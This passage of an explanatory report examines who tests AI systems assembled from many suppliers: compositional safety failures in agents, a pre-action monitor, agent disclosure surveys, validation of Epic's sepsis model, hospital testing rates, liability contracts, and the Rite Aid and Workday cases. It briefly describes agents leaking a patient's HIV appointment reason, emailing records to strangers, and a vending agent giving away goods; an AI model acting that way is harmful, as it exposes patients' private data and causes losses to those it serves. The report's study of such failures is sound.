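| Connector to patient records | Records-system company | Its existing contract with the hospital |
| Email tool | Email company | Its existing contract with the hospital |
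| Calendar tool | Volunteer programmer | Open-source licence, accepted by the maker |

Nobody is a party to all six of these contracts. The maker is a party to four and the hospital to three, including the one between them. Each contract could assign testing of the part it covers without mentioning the agent as a whole, although model developers' terms do make the maker responsible for evaluating outputs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen existing gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers, and call the resulting split in responsibility a "many hands" problem.

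### How safe parts can fail together

Suppose the hospital's agent follows a rule that authorised receptionists may see anything filed as appointment information. The maker changes the instructions to authorise an outside firm that answers the hospital's phones. It tests the change and finds that the firm sees only dates and times. The platform company then improves the memory so that the agent also files the reason for each appointment. The company tests this with the old instructions, under which only hospital staff see the reasons. Once both changes are live, a phone operator at the outside firm can read that a patient is coming in for HIV treatment.

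Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind experimentally in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They tested changes to an agent's memory, instructions, reusable procedures and tools, none of them designed to cause harm. For each pair of changes, they ran four versions of the agent: the original, two with one change each, and one with both. They counted a pair only if the first three versions were safe and neither change alone made the agent less useful. They then tested sets of three changes in the same way, keeping only those that were safe in every smaller combination.

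| Test environment | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible sets of three | Unsafe together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The rates vary so much partly because the third environment covers a far broader range of tasks, where two changes are less likely to affect each other. All the experiments used one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and one team assembled all the parts. The experiments show that parts that are safe separately can fail when combined, but not how often this happens in products whose parts come from separate companies. Separate companies would probably find these failures harder to prevent because, unlike the researchers, they might not be able to see every part.

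Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten entries in memory, ten instructions and ten tools, there are 300 ways to pair entries of different kinds and 1,000 ways to take one of each. Adding one tool creates 120 more combinations. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks a combination just before the agent acts on it. The monitor cut the failure rate to 1.27% or less in all three environments while checking only 20% to 34% of the proposed actions. But it relies on a record of all the parts and how they interact, which neither the hospital nor the maker would have.

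*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from parts that different people published. The researchers downloaded 1,520 "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent, from a registry called ClawHub. They scanned each skill for ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. The scan cleared 651 skills, which can form 211,575 pairs. The researchers then checked the pairs for the same ten combinations and flagged 22.25% of them.

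Most of those flags were false alarms. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, checked 200 of them, and the results suggest that about 18% of all the flags point to a real risk. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the pairs are risky, using a further assumption about pairs with several flags. A risky pair gives the agent the means to do harm, but an agent that asks the user before sending a file, or that keeps its skills separate, may never do any.

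A registry is well placed to run this check because it holds all the skills, while their publishers do not know what else a user has installed. Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond per installation, but it detects only the ten combinations on its list.

Two mathematical results show why approving parts one at a time cannot solve the problem. Suppose every tool that is safe alongside at least one other tool gets a certificate, and any two certified tools are supposed to be safe together. A tool that reads patient records is safe alongside a calculator, and a tool that sends email is safe alongside a calendar, so both get certificates. A hospital can then combine them and email a patient's records to a stranger. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that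 two agents that cannot reach a forbidden ability separately may reach it together.

A stricter certificate could avoid the contradiction by excluding any tool that reads patient records, but then the hospital's agent could not do its job. The proofs rule out a guarantee based on separate approvals, but they do not show that most combinations are dangerous. A hospital can still test the combination it intends to use.

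### Tests of models, tests of products, and what lies between

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that evaluators mostly examine either general models or finished applications. When evaluators do study the parts in between, such as system prompts and safety filters, they usually study them one at a time. Neumann and Singh call it a "cascade" when one part's output changes what the next part does, and they want audits to trace these effects across company boundaries.

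They illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A company database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Each part may have worked as its supplier intended.

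Neumann and Singh ran no experiment. Their only evidence is this example and a brief survey of published audits, and they do not count how many audits ignored interactions between parts. A test of the finished product could catch the failure in their example, because a tester who typed the employee's sentence into the chatbot would find that it led to a formal report. Neumann and Singh accept that application tests may detect these effects but say they often cannot identify the cause.

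The employer needs to know which supplier's part caused the failure so that it can tell whether to ask the database company, the classification service or the chatbot's maker for a repair, and which of them might owe it money under the contracts. The black-box method that Goh and colleagues propose would show that the product had failed but not which part was responsible. A log of what each part received and passed on would help identify the cause, and the US government's contract clause for language models calls for logs of agents' actions.

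A product test can also miss a combination that arises only later. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of this than the chatbot example, because the failures in those experiments appeared only after a second or third change. Some agents also choose their tools while they work, so they may use a tool that was not available during testing. The order of the parts can matter too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which several language models work through a question can change the result dramatically.

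A good result at one site also does not guarantee a good result at another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A hospital should therefore test an agent with its own staff and records, even if another hospital has already tested it.

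### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of what developers publish about their agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates found mainly by asking AI research tools. Each agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings and handle varied tasks. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. Each also needed at least one of wide public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI safety agreements and indexes.

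The 30 systems include 12 chat products with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each system, the team filled in 45 fields, such as the model it uses and how a user can stop it. The team relied on public information up to 31 December 2025 and ran no tests of its own. It gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

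| What the Index found | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Outside testing documented | 3 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

The two rows on outside testing do not cover four of the agents. The count of agent-specific system cards may be too high. It includes ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but for Claude Code's safety evaluations the Index cites a section of the card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. Business platforms had the most gaps, with no public information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products.

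Almost all the agents use OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and most of their developers buy the model from one of those companies. Staufer and colleagues say one advantage is that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. But they warn that buyers and regulators may get "false assurance" from documents that cover only the model, since an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. The hospital cannot learn from GPT's system card whether its agent emails the wrong patient. Nine of the agents let customers choose between several companies' models, and as with FoloToy's bear, testing with one model reveals little about the others.

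HubSpot's Breeze is a platform on which businesses set up agents for work such as sales. The Index describes it as a joint product that neither side fully understands, since HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the OpenAI model inside. HubSpot and several other platforms leave some safeguards to their customers. That is reasonable for safeguards that depend on the customer's business, such as rules on who may approve a refund, but less reasonable for safeguards against faults in HubSpot's own software.

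### Social harms that few evaluators cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) asks a similar question about general models. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published with a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test properly) on seven kinds of social impact. They also interviewed ten people, most of whom worked for model developers.

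| Social impact | Releases with nothing reported | Outside evaluations found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 91.9% | 0 |
| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% | 162 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65.1% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 154 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 164 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% | 1,388 |

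Outsiders mostly study what they can learn from a model's answers alone. Anyone with access can count hateful replies, but only the developer knows what it paid its moderators or how much electricity the training used. Outsiders can test privacy only in part, because they can try to make a model repeat personal data but can rarely check the data it learned from.

On average, outside evaluations scored 2.64 for detail and developers' reports 0.77. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because they score zero for every topic they leave out, while an outside study is included only if it evaluated something. The comparison also excludes finished products and models fine-tuned for particular uses. It therefore shows what a fine-tuner can learn from a developer's reports, but not what the fine-tuner or the hospital later tested.

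### Undisclosed tests and missing tests

Both studies count what companies publish, so a company that tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private looks the same as one that never tested it. Staufer and colleagues mark a field "None found" when they find no public information and "None" only when they can confirm that something does not exist. They report 25 agents without published results, but from that figure alone, the developers of anywhere from 0 to 25 of these agents could have run no internal safety tests.

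HubSpot's Breeze falls between these extremes. Outsiders know that a security firm tried to break into it, but HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results.

Reuel and colleagues found similar uncertainty about models. No developer stated in the documents they scored that it had deliberately left out a test. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model, and figures on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and a Mistral model also appeared well after release. A count of published results on release day would have recorded all of these as absent. The publication dates do not show when the developers did the work, so some of it may not have been done by release.

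The interviews suggest that both explanations are true, but for different harms. One employee of a for-profit developer said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad", which suggests they have figures to hide. Another said that most kinds of social impact lack meaningful evaluations, in which case there may be no results to publish. A third said that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect the business directly or are required by regulation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is.

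Companies' internal records would show which developers did not test their agents and which tested them but did not disclose it. For each harm, the records would need to show whether the company ran a test, when, on which version of the model, instructions and tools, and what it found. They would also need to list the tests the company decided not to run. An auditor could inspect these records in confidence and publish only the totals. If 15 of the 25 developers that disclosed no internal safety tests had in fact tested their agents, the number with no such tests would be 10 out of 30 (33%). If none had, it would be 25 out of 30 (83%). The first result would be a reason to require disclosure, and the second a reason to require testing.

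The auditor should choose the companies at random or have the power to inspect them all, because companies that volunteer their records are probably the ones that tested.

Without waiting for such an audit, a hospital could list in its purchase contract the harms it cares about, such as omitted allergies and emails to the wrong patient. For each harm, the agent's maker would have to state whether it had tested for it and attached the results, tested for it but withheld the results, or not tested for it. The hospital could then press for the withheld results and arrange the missing tests before the agent went live. A false answer would be a breach of contract, so the maker would have a reason to ask its own suppliers the same questions.

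## Hospitals that buy AI tools

As with agents, a clinical tool that tests well at one hospital may not do so at another, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, how staff write notes and how quickly the laboratory returns results. A well-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the US market leader in electronic health records, developed it.

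### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is above a chosen threshold. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63, measured over 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

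The results differed partly because Epic and the researchers were predicting slightly different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the cases the model flagged may have been ones they had noticed without it.

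Tests at other hospitals gave AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore could not have predicted from Epic's and Michigan's figures how well the model would work on its own wards.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. This time the measured AUCs, 0.82 to 0.92, were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The original model's AUCs at the same sites were 0.65 to 0.84.

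| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Alert score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out because there was no early blood count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

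Hospitals still need to test the new model locally, partly because each one has to choose an alert score. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's score of 37, and it would have needed local testing to find this out.

The last column shows the share of sepsis cases that the other columns leave out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The other columns therefore exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan they made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so an alert score of 14 would catch 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of the total. Epic cannot fix this by itself, because the share depends on how fast each hospital draws and processes blood.

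All four health systems had trained the new model on their own patients' data, so the results do not show how it performs without local training. The results may also slightly overstate its performance, because doctors were seeing its alerts, which could have prompted the antibiotic and blood culture orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using version 2, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

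### How many hospitals test

The best national evidence comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analyzed the 2023 survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Among those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy with their own data and 44% for bias.

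Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had built them themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger systems. Nong's team suggests that building a model and testing one take similar expertise. If so, hospitals that buy a model because they lack the expertise to build one will often lack the expertise to test it.

ONC, the US government's health technology office, published results from the 2024 survey. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. The share of users that had checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The averages conceal large differences:

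| Type of hospital, 2024 | Used predictive AI | Checked all or most models for accuracy | Checked all or most models for bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Uses the leading records company | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another records company | 50% | 52% | 45% |

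In 2023, 44% of independent hospitals and 66% of hospitals in systems had checked most of their models for accuracy. A year later, the gap had widened from 22 to 35 percentage points. The share fell slightly among independent hospitals. That fall could be chance, because only about 170 independent hospitals in the sample used predictive AI, but they clearly did not improve as hospitals in systems did.

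Customers of Epic, the leading health records company, tested more than other hospitals, while Nong found that hospitals relying on their records supplier's models tested less. Both findings can be true, because Epic's customers may be larger and richer on average, and many build their own models as well as using Epic's.

Hospitals described their own testing, and the survey did not ask how thorough it was. A hospital that reviewed twenty alerts and one that followed 30,000 patients could both say they had checked a model for accuracy. About half of the hospitals did not respond, and those with little interest in AI may have been less likely to respond. The true rates of careful testing are therefore probably lower than the reported rates.

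Nearly every hospital had made someone accountable for evaluating models. Only 3% told ONC that none of the listed people or committees had this duty. Even so, more than half of independent hospitals had not checked most of their models, so assigning the duty did not ensure that the models were tested.

These figures all concern predictive models, but hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. A third used AI to summarise patients' charts when one nurse handed over to another, and 26% when a patient arrived from another place of care. Both uses are similar to the note summariser. The paper does not report how many hospitals tested such tools locally.

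AI-written summaries are harder to test than sepsis scores. A hospital can compare the scores with its records of which patients developed sepsis, largely by computer, but checking summaries takes clinicians' time. A hospital that barely manages to test its sepsis model is unlikely to test its summariser any better.

### What lawyers say about hospitals' contracts

A hospital that cannot test a tool thoroughly might try to get the supplier to test it, or at least to pay for mistakes. Mello and Guha (2024) write in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that negotiating licences carefully is an important way for hospitals to reduce their liability. In advice published by Stanford Medicine, they recommend that hospitals push back on disclaimers, seek indemnities, and require the information they need to assess and monitor the tool.

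Mello told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that hospitals had strong bargaining power because many vendors wanted to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data. This is encouraging for a large university hospital, but a 25-bed hospital has much less data to offer, and a vendor would lose little by refusing its terms.

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. The advice does not rest on a count of contracts. Disputes that the parties settle privately may never produce a decision, and court decisions can show how a clause affects a case but not how many hospitals have signed one. The TermScout figures on AI vendors' contracts do not show that number either, because they do not separate medical products from others.

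*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because a clause in its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

If the summariser's maker has a similar clause and a doctor prescribes penicillin after reading a summary that omits the patient's allergy, the maker can argue that the prescription was the doctor's decision. The clause therefore gives the maker less reason to count how often its summaries omit allergies. Another court might well decide differently, particularly if the maker had advertised the tool as a way to avoid reading the notes.

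Hospitals also have legal reasons to test. Medical Economics (2025) reports that they may be liable if they fail to vet their tools properly, and lists validation, training and auditing among their duties. It adds that vendor contracts and indemnities can shift liability long before a case reaches court. A hospital could therefore owe a patient damages for failing to validate a tool and have no right to recover any of the money from the company that made it.

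Vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially where they use data to improve models for other clients, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. A vendor can also reasonably object that it does not control how a hospital uses its tool. Epic, for example, should not have to pay because a hospital chose a bad score for triggering alerts after Epic had explained how to choose one. This is a good argument against indemnities that cover everything, but not against indemnities for faults in the model itself.

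A disclaimer can at least warn the buyer. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes (tools that write up a consultation from a recording), describes advice from Ontario that buyers should ask how the vendor trained, tested and validated its tool. Under that advice, they should also be cautious if the vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since healthcare usually is one. A vendor may have little choice about including such a disclaimer if the developer of its model forbids clinical use.

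*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* has a more ambitious list of terms for hospitals to negotiate:

- notice of changes that materially affect the tool's performance
- validation evidence, including results for different groups of patients
- version histories and audit logs
- audits by qualified independent reviewers
- the right to pause the tool or, where feasible, return to an earlier version

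The last right would especially help a hospital without a testing team, because the hospital could keep using a version it had checked until someone had time to check the new one. The supplier could promise this only if its model developer kept the old model running or the supplier had its own copy of the weights.

### The American Medical Association's liability brief

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, published a framework for deciding who should be responsible when clinical AI causes harm. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework builds on the AMA's earlier guidance on how organisations should govern these tools.

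The AMA's framework gives developers, the organisations that deploy their tools, and physicians distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. Its main argument is that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). A hospital or medical practice that promises to cover the vendor's losses may end up paying for a fault in software it could not inspect.

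Two weeks later the AMA called for legislation along similar lines. Bettelheim reports what it wants from each party:

| Party | What the AMA wants, November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies | Carry adequate liability insurance, and disclose their products' limitations and performance data |
| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors | Be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a product |
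| Physicians | Have legal protection if they used the product as intended |

The rule on required use extends an older AMA position. Nashville Medical News quotes earlier AMA principles under which anyone who requires the use of AI takes on all applicable liability, and developers of autonomous clinical systems accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

Of these proposals, disclosure would probably help hospitals most with testing. If the summariser's maker had to publish how often the tool omits allergies, and on what kind of notes, a hospital could see whether anyone had tested it on patients like its own. The insurance requirement might also lead to testing, but so many insurers exclude generative AI that some small vendors might be unable to buy the required policy.

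Protecting doctors from liability for trusting a summary gives them less reason to open the full notes, and in the penicillin example that check might have been the last chance to catch the error. The AMA replies that doctors often can't make such checks. For example, a physician may be unable to verify the inputs to a plausible recommendation that rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. This argument is persuasive for a risk score that draws on hundreds of data points, but weaker for a summary of notes that the doctor could read in ten minutes. Even then, a hospital that bought the tool to save those ten minutes can hardly blame the doctor for not reading the notes.

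The AMA's proposals move liability away from doctors, whom it represents. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the tools, because they find it hard to identify flaws in a system whose inner workings they cannot see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position conflicts with what hospitals want.

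The FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Much of the AI in hospitals does not meet it, so the FDA alone will not settle who should test these tools for safety.

### Sharing the work

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organisations advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to assess its risks and biases, and to monitor it after launch. The guidance is voluntary, and the organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

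If the Joint Commission made local testing a condition of accreditation, hospitals would take it very seriously. But almost all hospitals already have someone accountable for evaluation, and a stricter duty would not give a small hospital the staff or the number of patients it needs for testing.

Suppose a 25-bed hospital treats 25 patients with sepsis in a year, and its model flags 15 of them in time. The measured detection rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Michigan, by comparison, had 1,345 cases in four months. Even with an excellent statistician, a small hospital would need years to collect enough cases to tell whether its model worked, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

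If 20 such hospitals combined their results, they would have 500 cases in a year. A measured rate of 60% would then mean a true rate of roughly 56% to 64%. They could do this without pooling patient records. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each health system and compared only the results, so no patient data left any site.

The same study shows that pooling can hide failures at individual hospitals. The average of 20 hospitals could look fine even if the model failed at two of them, perhaps because their laboratories were slow. The hospitals would still need a simple local check, such as counting how many sepsis patients had no usable score. If each hospital had trained the model on its own patients, they would be testing 20 related models rather than one.

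The Coalition for Health AI earlier promoted a different way to share the work, a network of assurance laboratories that would test vendors' tools on data from several health systems. A laboratory could employ the statisticians and clinicians that a small hospital lacks, and hundreds of buyers could use one report. Critics, including some members of Congress, worried about conflicts of interest if large health systems or technology companies helped judge other companies' products. A laboratory that depends on vendors' fees would also have a reason to be lenient.

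A third possibility is to share the test material. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) has asked the government to support shared benchmarking datasets and evaluation frameworks. For the summariser, the dataset might consist of 1,000 invented patient files with known allergies, which any hospital could run through the tool in an afternoon. Vendors might train their products on public files, so someone would have to keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly.

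### What a small hospital can find out

The 25-bed hospital could also buy the note summariser on the maker's standard terms. If the contract makes the hospital responsible for validating the tool, the hospital must test it. It usually has permission to run its own notes through the tool, but it should check that it can share the results with other hospitals. If the tool causes a harm that nobody tested for, disclaimers and a liability cap leave most of the cost with the hospital, its doctors and, if neither can pay, the patient.

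It is unclear who has the access and information needed to test the tool. Its maker has never seen the hospital's notes, and the hospital has no analyst and too few cases to measure rare errors. A large hospital can solve most of these problems by hiring staff.

Some of these tools may suit small hospitals well. Researchers who studied the original sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network thought such models might be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The second version also did better at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. But without a local test, a small hospital cannot tell whether a tool works well or poorly there.

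The hospital's contract could require the supplier to do the analysis. The hospital would give the supplier secure access to 500 past notes, and the supplier would have to report every allergy missing from the AI summaries before the hospital paid the first year's fee. A nurse or pharmacist could check 50 of the summaries against the notes to see whether the supplier had counted honestly. At ten minutes each, that would take a little over eight hours, which even a very small hospital could manage.

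## Rite Aid and Workday: when regulators and courts look past the contract

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, accepted a vendor's disclaimer for a facial recognition system. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid, alleging that it had not checked the system at all. Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

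### The case against Rite Aid

Rite Aid allegedly used the system in hundreds of stores from at least October 2012 to July 2020, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. The FTC's complaint (2023) describes how it worked. Rite Aid and its vendors built a database, with at least tens of thousands of entries, of photographs of people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. Cameras photographed customers, and the software compared them with the database. If a match scored above a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their phones, generally without the score. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

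The first of Rite Aid's two vendors disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification in its contract and made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its facial recognition. The second vendor's alerts included a warning that they showed only a "PROBABLE match".

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked the first vendor whether it had tested the software for accuracy. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no test results. Since 2016, Rite Aid had had a written policy of asking new vendors for any security assessments of their technology, and it could have asked about accuracy in the same way.

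A pilot test need not have been expensive either. Rite Aid could have added photographs of 200 employees from another state to the database and counted the alerts those photographs set off in the pilot stores, nearly all of which would have been false.

The first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second did, but between December 2019 and July 2020 employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. They still recorded thousands of false matches.

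In the same months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the photograph. Travel could explain some of these, but more than 2,000 alerts came so soon before or after another alert for the same photograph in a distant store that one person could hardly have caused both. A photograph added in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Rite Aid could have found these patterns with a simple analysis of its alerts.

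The FTC alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were especially likely to suffer from the errors, partly because of where Rite Aid put the cameras. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Alerts were also more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the name in the database was typically feminine. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This evidence is indirect, since nobody had counted errors by race or sex. In one case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a photograph they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". In another store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

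Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023). It said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier.

Under the settlement, Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition for five years and delete the biometric information it had collected, but it paid no fine, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). The order also required Rite Aid to test any similar system it used later for inaccurate and biased results, both before launch and regularly afterwards, and to stop using the system if it could not control the risks. These duties did not apply to Rite Aid's vendors or to other shops.

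### How a disclaimer leaves the buyer exposed

Rite Aid's contract settled only what the vendor owed Rite Aid. Customers had not signed it, and the FTC was enforcing American consumer protection law instead. That law prohibits business practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. Rite Aid's customers could hardly avoid the cameras, because the company did not tell them it used facial recognition and instructed employees not to reveal it. The FTC therefore concluded that Rite Aid could reasonably have done more to protect them, including testing.

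The disclaimer made Rite Aid's position worse because it gave the company reason to check the technology. In its guidance to other businesses, the FTC stressed that Rite Aid had used the technology even though the vendor had expressly declined to vouch for its accuracy.

Suppose a vendor warrants to a shop that fewer than 1% of its system's alerts will be wrong, but 20% are, and the shop pays $200,000 to customers it wrongly accused. The shop can try to recover the money from the vendor. It should still have noticed the errors, but it can tell a regulator that it had some reason to trust the system. It would have neither option if it had accepted a disclaimer and run no tests.

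The FTC did not sue the vendors. It had good reasons to pursue Rite Aid first, since Rite Aid chose the photographs and told employees what to do about a match. The first vendor had warned Rite Aid that photo quality was "extremely important", yet Rite Aid regularly added blurred or badly lit pictures. Even an excellent test by the vendor would not have shown how the software performed with those pictures. Still, a vendor's disclaimer binds neither regulators nor customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

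A deployer also cannot pass responsibility to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website less than another.

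### Workday and the employers that use its software

The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* is the vendor. Workday sells recruitment software to employers, and Derek Mobley sued it in 2023 after employers that used the software turned him down. He and other applicants allege that the software screens out people because of their race, age or disability. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the claims that survived two early rounds of motions concern *disparate impact*, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

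Workday did not hire or reject anyone itself, so the applicants argued that it acted as the employers' *agent*. If an employer pays a recruitment firm to sift applications and the firm discards those from older people, the firm has been doing the employer's job. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that in July 2024 the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates to its software. The degree of automation weighed heavily in that decision, so a vendor whose product only sorts applications by date faces less legal risk.

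The ruling let the claim continue, but it did not establish that Workday was an agent or that its software was biased. Later rulings have not settled either point:

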